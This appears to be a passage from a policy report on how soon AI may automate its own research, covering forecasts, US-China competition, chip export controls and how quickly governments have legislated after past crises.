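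2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after some months the figure is nearer ten.

On similar assumptions, Ord's figure of 1.4 would require researchers to work only about three times as fast, before the third step. Cotra notes that her figure of ten fits the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report from their best internal model. But those reports came from informal Slack polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing.

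The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at these low success rates more than doubled in seven months. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only a quarter of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

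The writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures refute the most alarming charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Converting benchmark scores into METR's horizons gives estimates 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

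His criticism is strongest on dependability. At a success rate near 50%, OpenAI's figures suggest a horizon of a few hours on real work, while benchmark-based estimates for the best models are 30 to 40 hours. METR had expected a gap of up to about this size, roughly tenfold, because an expert who knows the project works faster than the outsiders METR times. So agents may be improving quickly at work that a person will check, but slowly at work that nobody will check. Progress on checked work is enough to speed up research, but to do research without people, a company would need agents that are dependable on unchecked work.

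Direct tests of research ability are consistent with this. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already heavily optimised. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports gains of about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Two older models made no real progress. METR very roughly estimates that people had needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The companies' unreleased models may do better.

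Chan and colleagues calculated what would happen after full automation, but nobody has shown that any company has reached that point. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in its conclusions about them. Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is two years of progress in one, plausibly because of AI. In August the company said it had not reached this threshold. According to Rodriguez, by late November it had stated in a filing for a share sale that it had.

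### Forecasts of what, and by whom

The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated when the "automated coder" would arrive, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After METR's assessment, the forecasters turned to a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

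Larger groups have given much later dates, but for other events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The Metaculus dates below come from the July 2026 question list on its website, where anyone can submit a forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) extrapolates from the trend in task length. OpenAI's date is a target the company set for itself, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

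| Who | When asked or published | Event | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures | August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 |
| AI Futures forecasters | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | AI can do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027, if the trend holds |
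| OpenAI | 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |
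| AI Impacts, AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

The last two rows come from the same survey. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two events should happen at about the same time, but the change of wording moved the median by 69 years. Metaculus' dates are four years apart partly because its later event also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. Taken at face value, together these imply only about a 40% chance of such AI by 2050.

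Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same definition and model in August, but their medians were more than two years apart. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Part of the gap between the short and long forecasts also comes from timing, since both large surveys predate METR's assessment.

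Most of these dates are for what AI will be able to do, not for when it will be too late to act. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, lists that date separately as the "point of no return". It could come long after the first automated researcher if the company keeps control of its systems and a government can still shut them down, but Lifland fears it could come within 3 to 12 months.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

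The most famous early forecasts of human-level machines were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Recent forecasts have often been too slow. *Thousands of AI Authors* reports that the median forecast for when machines will do every task better than people moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, retracts a forecast for 2026. That forecast had already begun to look too slow in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 programming tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year and now says he was seriously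 wrong.

*AI 2027* has been both too fast and too slow. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as described, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. Then METR's assessment implied that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Under Kokotajlo's model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

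The same forecasters have changed their dates repeatedly. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), and by August he had moved it to November 2027. Lifland moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 in roughly three months. Good forecasters update on new evidence, but a date that can move by three years in three months may move back, especially when it rests heavily on one assessment whose best evidence is secret.

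### Two years or twenty

A government that waits for forecasters to agree will probably wait too long if the short forecasts are right. It can act before they agree, because some measures are worth taking even if a short timeline is unlikely. Suppose a reporting rule costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm if powerful AI arrives within two years, but has no benefit otherwise. The rule is worth having if the chance of powerful AI arriving that soon is above 1%. A pause that prevented the same harm but cost $50 billion would be worth it only if the chance were above 50%. These figures are invented, and assuming a large enough harm can justify almost any measure. But they show why people who disagree about timelines could still agree on reporting and testing, and why they are unlikely to agree on a pause.

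Even the researchers whose median forecast was 2047 gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2027. Likewise, someone who expects automated research next year should allow for a later date. Thezvi, who expects rapid progress, writes that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 date would leave, and also bad if it has no fallback if progress takes longer. An if-then statute with an expiry date could avoid both faults.

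Governments could also reduce the uncertainty about how much time they have. Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence from the public, but Congress could subpoena the company for it. Thezvi endorses this idea, which the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested, and says legislators should want to read the unredacted report. A subpoena would take much less time than passing a law, and legislators would learn more from the report than from another survey about whether they have two years.

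## How far international competition shortens the time

Most forecasts already assume today's level of competition between companies and countries. That competition can shorten the time governments have in three ways. It can make companies develop AI faster, so that whatever ends governments' chance to act happens sooner. It can make governments unwilling to restrict their own companies, so that rules arrive later. It can also make the deadline depend on a rival's progress, because a country that slows down may still face a dangerous model built elsewhere.

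Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away and a law against it will take 20 months. The law comes too late if racing brings the capability forward to month 18, or if fear of falling behind delays the vote by six months. If the country slows its own companies so that they need 36 months, a rival that was five months behind them still reaches the capability in month 29.

A rival country's progress is the only competitive pressure that a government cannot control. American companies would still race each other if China had no AI industry, and American law could restrain all of them. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, there is little chance of the race easing while so many labs are building models of nearly the same ability.

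People can also wrongly blame rivalry for delays that have other causes. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which seemed to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. The Trump administration was then still debating how to release two more advanced Anthropic models safely. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) attributes the slow preparations to infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure risk, though a rival's release does make each week of review seem harder to justify.

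### Why racers take fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model to examine why teams competing to build the first very powerful AI might skimp on precautions. Each team has a random capability, c, between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of them). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

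A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ. If the leader takes precautions s, the second team can overtake by taking slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team will therefore overtake if es is greater than Δ, so the leader can stay in front only by keeping its precautions at or below Δ/e.

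With a lead of 0.1 and hostility of 0.5, the leader's precautions are 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Either doubling the lead or halving the hostility would reduce that chance to 60%. Once the lead is at least as large as the hostility, the leader can take every precaution.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With n teams, the average gap between them is μ/(n + 1). Information can also increase the danger. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each takes precautions of μ/(ne), up to the maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is then 50%, compared with 67% when both teams know both capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, an extra team sometimes lowers the danger.

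These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure c, s or e. The model also assumes that one team wins everything, that the teams cannot make agreements and that no government regulates them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, instead describes a continuing contest for advantage with no finish line. A team that could catch up after losing has less reason to gamble on winning now.

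The model also treats every precaution as a loss of speed. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that a data centre secure enough to contain a dangerous AI would also help keep out Chinese spies. This precaution might therefore protect the leader's lead rather than shorten it.

### Is the race worth winning?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because the more power superintelligence is expected to give, the more dangerous it is to race for it. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a rival government that believes this has a reason to attack before the leader finishes. An AI strong enough to defeat a great power might also be too strong for its makers to control. Even if they could control it, it would give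 a few people enough power to threaten the democracy they were trying to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other did too, and races only because it fears the other won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, better ways for the two countries to check on each other could be enough to stop the race.

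Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against people who want to race because they expect superintelligence. Alexander doubts that Chinese leaders expect it, since they seem content to follow a year or two behind and win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. A government that sees AI as a very useful industrial technology has less reason to fear what it is racing to build, so the argument gives it little reason to stop.

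Other writers accept that states will threaten each other and hope the threats will restrain them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that if a state saw a rival close to dominance through AI, it would sabotage the rival's project, perhaps by hacking its training runs or, at worst, by bombing its data centres. If both sides expect this, neither should try for dominance. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

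Deterrence of this kind could give governments more time, because a country that expected sabotage would gain little by rushing. But it requires each side to know when the other is getting too close. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether the AI inside has started to run its own research. METR could not be sure what was holding back Anthropic's progress even after weeks inside the company with its cooperation. A hostile government would know less and might have to act on suspicion. It would also have to do enough damage to delay the work, which is difficult if the work can move to another data centre.

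### How far behind is China?

The best Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to the research institute Epoch AI. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. For a given day, it takes the best Chinese model available and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher. The comparison covers models up to December 2025.

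Using a similar method, Epoch AI found that models with published weights, from any country, lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. That figure counts an open model as having caught up if the older closed model isn't significantly better. The lag is six months if the open model must have the higher score. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for.

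Most leading Chinese models have had published weights, so the gap between countries is similar to the open-weight gap. The first suggests how soon a rival state will have a capability, and the second suggests how soon criminals could have it too. Britain's AI Security Institute has put the open-weight gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. That estimate is more useful to someone defending a hospital network, but it is little help in judging the gap in biology or automated research. Anthropic also reports that Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models closed, which would make open-weight comparisons a poorer guide to China.

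Comparisons of Chinese and US models from the second half of 2026 vary widely. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came third in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap no longer held, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth by mid-September.

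In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3% behind the best American one on the LiveBench benchmark, with a score of 81.1 to 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. A month later, the best Chinese model was 28% behind on Artificial Analysis's index, with 47 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. Neither percentage measures the gap in time, and the last few points on a test may take many months to gain.

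Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests the lag could reach nine months as American companies get better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. The nine-month figure is partly a guess about how well Chinese companies will do without distillation.

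A reasonable working estimate is that Chinese models lag American ones by four to seven months, but this covers only released models. American companies held back several models in 2026, so the gap between the best internal models may be larger. These comparisons also don't measure how far behind China is in automating AI research, which could matter most if AI starts to speed up its own development.

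### A lead as time to spend

Suppose a rival is L months behind the leader and both are moving at the same speed. If the leader slows to a fraction r of its old pace, then after t months it has made rt months' worth of progress at the old pace, and the rival has made t months' worth. The rival catches up when t = L + rt, or after L/(1 − r) months.

If L is between 4 and 7 months, a leader that halves its pace stays ahead for 8 to 14 months. A leader slowed 2% by a rule stays ahead for 200 to 350 months, or roughly 17 to 29 years. The table also shows cases where the rival changes speed. All paces are relative to the speed at which both started.

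| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Months until level, L = 4 | Months until level, L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 100% | 200 | 350 |
| 90% | 100% | 40 | 70 |
| 50% | 100% | 8 | 14 |
| 50% | 75% | 16 | 28 |
| 50% | 125% | 5 | 9 |
| 0% | 100% | 4 | 7 |

If the rival's pace doesn't change, a leader that is L months ahead can delay its own progress by only L months in total before the rival draws level. Stopping for four months delays it by four months, and so does halving its pace for eight. Slowing gently spreads the same delay over a longer period.

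The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the rival's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. Chinese companies would have less to copy if the leader slowed down. In September, three American security agencies said that Chinese developers had deliberately extracted abilities from American models, The Korea Times reports. If the leader halved its pace and the rival slowed to 75% of its old speed, the rival would need twice as long to catch up as it would at its old speed. If it slowed to the leader's speed, it would never catch up. But a rival that saw a chance to win might invest more and speed up.

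The formula also depends on steady progress. If AI research became automated and progress kept accelerating, a lead of a few months could grow into a very large difference in ability, or disappear if the rival automated its research first. Someone who expects this before 2029 should not count on using up the lead gradually.

Alexander argues that, because America is ahead, safety bills would hardly affect its race with China. His examples include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make large developers publish safety plans and report serious dangers. He estimates that testing a model for catastrophic abilities would cost a large company about $25 million, compared with $25–75 billion to train a model of the GPT-6 generation. People at AI companies told him the full burden, including delay and extra staff, might be 1% of training costs. He thinks outside audits and checks on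 the location of chips might add another 1%.

If a 2% cost means 2% slower progress, it shortens a lead by about two weeks over the two-year horizon. Even if Alexander's figure is five times too low and progress slows by 10%, the lead shrinks by 2.4 months, which is about a third of a seven-month lead but more than half of a four-month one. But he also estimates that ten times as much computing power is worth one to two years, in which case 2% less would set a company back by only three to six days.

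The calculation supports Alexander on disclosure and testing, though his 1% comes from informal conversations. It doesn't cover rules that make companies wait. Even an inexpensive test would set the best public models back a month if it delayed every release by a month. The setback would stay at a month if the company could work on the next model meanwhile, but it would grow with every generation if the company had to stop. So Amodei's 60 to 90 days between generations could use up much more of the lead than any of the bills Alexander discusses.

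### Lengthening the lead with chip controls

A government can also try to lengthen the lead. Training a frontier model takes a great many advanced chips. American companies design these chips, and factories make them with machines from a few allied countries. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted exports of these chips and machines to China. If China has less computing power, its companies should fall further behind, and American companies could slow down for longer without losing the lead.

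Anthropic uses two scenarios for 2028 to argue that international competition shortens the time governments have to act. In the first, the US government stops chip smuggling, remote use of chips abroad and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules. In the second, the US government leaves these loopholes open or relaxes the controls, and China is only a few months behind. Anthropic expects that in such a close race, companies would release models with fewer precautions and governments would be reluctant to regulate. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model gives the same result when the lead is small.

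Under the formula, a 12- to 24-month lead would let American companies work at half speed for two to four years, compared with the 8 to 14 months possible now. But the paper presents these leads as scenarios and doesn't calculate how much each measure would add. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that the controls would hold back.

The flow of chips to China could affect the American lead much more than safety laws could. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much with smuggling. If the United States allowed large exports, the ratio would fall to about two. By Alexander's conversion, a fall from ten to two would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. This is a rough upper estimate because it treats one year's new chips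 as each country's whole stock.

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a fairly advanced chip, to approved Chinese customers. The conditions set in January included outside review and limits tied to Nvidia's American sales, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped shipments. The approvals show what the administration was willing to sell, but they had not increased China's computing power by May.

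Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. A 2023 rule banned exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it was unclear whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. Data centres with such chips multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Commerce Department announced a rule to close this loophole on 15 November 2026. BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it to act.

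The rule took effect four days later. It requires a licence to supply chips for a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

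Agencies normally collect comments before they issue a rule, but the remote-access rule is already in force while the Commerce Department takes comments until 19 January, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Rivalry with China therefore made the government act faster than usual, though the remote-access loophole had been open for about three years.

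The speed carries a legal risk, because a company could argue in court that the department lacks authority over computing power provided as a service. The department used to say that its export rules did not cover such services, and it had asked Congress to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Yet the rule may already be having an effect. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to chips.

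Congress may soon make the controls harder to undo. In 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to the annual defence bill, which would have given American customers priority for advanced chips. Negotiators removed the act after the White House opposed it. By November 2026 the Senate's new defence bill contained three other measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The measures gained support after the Democrats won Congress and a scandal broke over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspected of smuggling chips.

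Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the last of the committee chairs agreed on 3 December to include all three chip measures in the final text of the defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips more advanced than the H200. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips sold abroad, so that officials could tell if they ended up in China. The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Neither chamber had passed the final bill when Eastland wrote, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

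According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent. An 18-month ban that began in January 2027 could end in July 2028. The government might then have to decide again whether to allow sales of advanced chips to China, just when many forecasters expect AI to be advancing fastest.

Opponents say the controls will help Chinese chipmakers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the controls with a 1998 law he voted for, which put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign companies responded by making satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

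Those figures don't show that China has replaced Nvidia. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also points out that Beijing was spending heavily on chipmaking before the controls began. The former congressman could still be right about the longer term, because controls could hold China back until 2029 and yet leave it with a stronger chip industry in 2035. Someone who believes in the two-year horizon has more reason to accept that trade-off than someone who expects AI to change the world over decades.

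Chip controls may also make China more hostile. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the precautions a leader can take depend on its lead divided by hostility, so doubling both would leave no more room for precautions than before. A larger American lead might also make China more willing to sabotage American data centres. These are reasons to combine chip controls with talks. Anthropic supports this, but thinks the talks will go better once the American lead is large.

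Chip controls also don't slow American companies. If those companies keep working at full speed, automated research could arrive in the United States on the same date whether China is six months or two years behind. The controls would give governments more time to prepare for it only if Washington used some of the longer lead to slow American companies. Anthropic's May paper doesn't recommend that, but Amodei did in September, and Trump rejected the idea within days.

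## How fast governments have made law for new technologies and after crises

The Commerce Department's rule on remote access to chips took effect four days after the department announced it. Legislatures usually need much longer. The earlier example assumed that a testing law would take 12 months to pass and another 24 to bind anyone. The dates of real laws give some idea of how typical those figures are.

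In the table below, the trigger is the event that started the pressure for a law. Where no single event did so, time is counted from the invention or the first official proposal.

| Law | Trigger | Enacted | Applied | Months to enact | Further months to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act, on surveillance and terrorism (US) | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | October 2001 | October 2001 | 1.5 | 0 |
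| Drug amendments (US) | Thalidomide scandal reaches the US press, July 1962 | October 1962 | October 1962, for new drugs | 3 | 0 |
| COVID certificate, for travel (EU) | Vaccination starts across the EU, December 2020 | June 2021 | July 2021 | 6 | Under 1 |
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act, on company accounts (US) | Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | July 2002 | August 2002 to November 2004 | 8 | 1 to 28 |
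| Atomic Energy Act (US) | Hiroshima, August 1945 | August 1946 | January 1947 | 12 | 5 |
| GDPR, on personal data (EU) | Commission's proposal, January 2012 | April 2016 | May 2018 | 51 | 25 |
| Dodd–Frank Act, on banks (US) | Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | July 2010 | July 2015, for limits on banks' own trading | 22 | 60 |
| Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (UK) | First birth by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), July 1978 | November 1990 | August 1991 | 147 | 9 |
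| Air Commerce Act (US) | First powered flight, December 1903 | May 1926 | December 1926 | 269 | 7 |

Five of the nine laws began to apply within a year and a half of their trigger, so a government can pass and apply a law within two years. The other four took more than six years, although parts of Dodd–Frank applied sooner.

How long a law takes to apply depends largely on how much the people it covers have to change. The Patriot Act mostly gave officials new powers, which they could use the day President Bush signed it. Sarbanes–Oxley made executives certify their companies' accounts within a month, but large companies had until November 2004, almost three years after Enron collapsed, to get auditors to examine their internal controls. A duty to test AI models looks more like the audit requirement, because nobody has written the tests yet.

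The choice of trigger also makes some laws look faster than they were. The 1962 amendments took 34 months from the start of Senate hearings on drugs in December 1959. The EU certificate took nearly 17 months from the World Health Organization's declaration of a health emergency in January 2020. And the table leaves out enforcement. Regulators imposed the first large GDPR fine, €50 million on Google, in January 2019, seven years after the Commission's proposal.

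### The Atomic Energy Act, 1945–46

The US government began work on a law on atomic energy while the bomb was still secret. A group of officials and scientists called the Interim Committee wrote a draft, which reached President Truman shortly after the war ended, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On 3 October 1945, eight weeks after Hiroshima, Truman called on Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill quickly. The bill proposed a commission with sweeping powers over atomic research. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, told the House that only government control could prevent misuse.

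The army had helped to draft the bill, and many of the project's scientists thought it gave soldiers too much power over research (The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). They also wanted to discuss their work openly again now that the war was over. They were good at getting attention because the public was in awe of people who had built such a weapon (National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). Truman withdrew his support for the bill.

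Senator Brien McMahon got the Senate to set up a special committee, which he chaired. It held daily hearings until 20 December, when he introduced a replacement bill that put civilians in charge. Groves objected to the bill's weak security provisions and to civilian custody of the weapons, but the Senate approved it on 1 June 1946, as Atomic Archive reports. Truman signed it on 1 August. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over the project's factories, laboratories and staff on 1 January 1947, according to FRASER's *United States Atomic Energy Commission*.

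Congress rejected its first atomic energy bill and still passed a law within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima. Starting again added only about 11 weeks, partly because debate over the first bill had made the main disagreements clear.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 counts against the claim that rivalry leaves no room for binding rules. American politicians expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb, and they responded by putting the whole technology under a government monopoly. But they did not use the law to slow the work. After Canada revealed a Soviet spy ring in February 1946, Congress tightened the bill's secrecy provisions so much that the United States could no longer share atomic information even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Rivalry helped to pass a law that kept the technology from a rival, much as it has helped export controls on chips.

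Because the government already owned the industry, Congress was mostly deciding which officials would run it. No company stood to lose a product or had shareholders who might sue.

### The drug amendments of 1962

Under a 1938 law, an American company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not stop it within 60 days (FDA). The company had to show that the drug was safe, but not that it worked. Senator Estes Kefauver had campaigned for several years to tighten these rules, and Congress had seemed ready to block his reforms or allow only mild ones, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*.

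In July 1962 Kefauver told the press about thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies in other countries. He later said his bill had been losing momentum. The FDA had never approved thalidomide, because a reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was not satisfied that it was safe. But while the application was pending, the manufacturer had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients in what the company called clinical trials. At least 207 were pregnant, and 17 later reported having deformed infants (Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*). President Kennedy signed the amendments on 10 October, less than three months after the story broke.

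The law that passed was only loosely connected to the scandal. Its best-known provision requires companies to prove that a drug works, but nobody had complained that thalidomide failed as a sedative. Kefauver had been working on effectiveness and prices since 1959, and the scandal helped pass some of his existing proposals. Congress dropped his proposal to make companies license their patents to competitors after three years, which would have lowered prices. It did add a requirement that doctors generally get patients' consent before testing drugs on them, which the scandal had shown was necessary.

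Sarbanes–Oxley had a similar history. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, the House passed a fairly mild bill in April, and a Senate committee approved a stricter one in June. A week later the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had misstated its accounts by billions of dollars. The Senate passed the stricter bill unanimously, and Bush signed the final version 35 days after WorldCom's announcement.

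In both cases the scandal determined when Congress voted, but most of the text came from people who had been working on it for months or years. If Congress wanted to legislate quickly after an AI disaster, it would probably pass whatever serious bill was already in committee, including the parts unrelated to the disaster.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Many of them worked with *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some worried that an altered strain might escape and spread a toxin or cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the danger. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from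 animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research after a pause. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes four days of argument between specialists who each feared that outsiders would restrict their field. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told them about negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing their rules. This frightened the scientists into uniting. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the meeting approved it the next day with four or five votes against. James Watson, who had helped to call for the pause, opposed the statement.

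The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories one day after the meeting ended. On 23 June 1976 it issued full guidelines, which sorted experiments by apparent danger and required safer laboratories for the riskier ones. So 23 months after Berg's committee called for restraint, most American research of this kind was under detailed rules, though Congress had not passed a law.

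Donald Fredrickson, who became the NIH's director in 1975, preferred guidelines to regulations because scientists would accept them more readily and the agency could revise them more easily. Scientists followed the guidelines partly out of professional duty and partly because they might otherwise lose their grants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The risk of losing grants probably mattered, since a number of outside laboratories had broken an agreement about precautions that the NIH asked them to sign when it began sharing risky hybrid viruses in 1972.

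Environmental Law Reporter (1977) wrote that people had nearly reached a consensus that Congress would follow with some federal law, and that only its scope and strictness remained to be settled. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) counts 14 different bills between the guidelines and the end of 1978, none of which became law. Some would have set up commissions to study the subject, and others would have required licences, with fines or prison for those who broke the rules.

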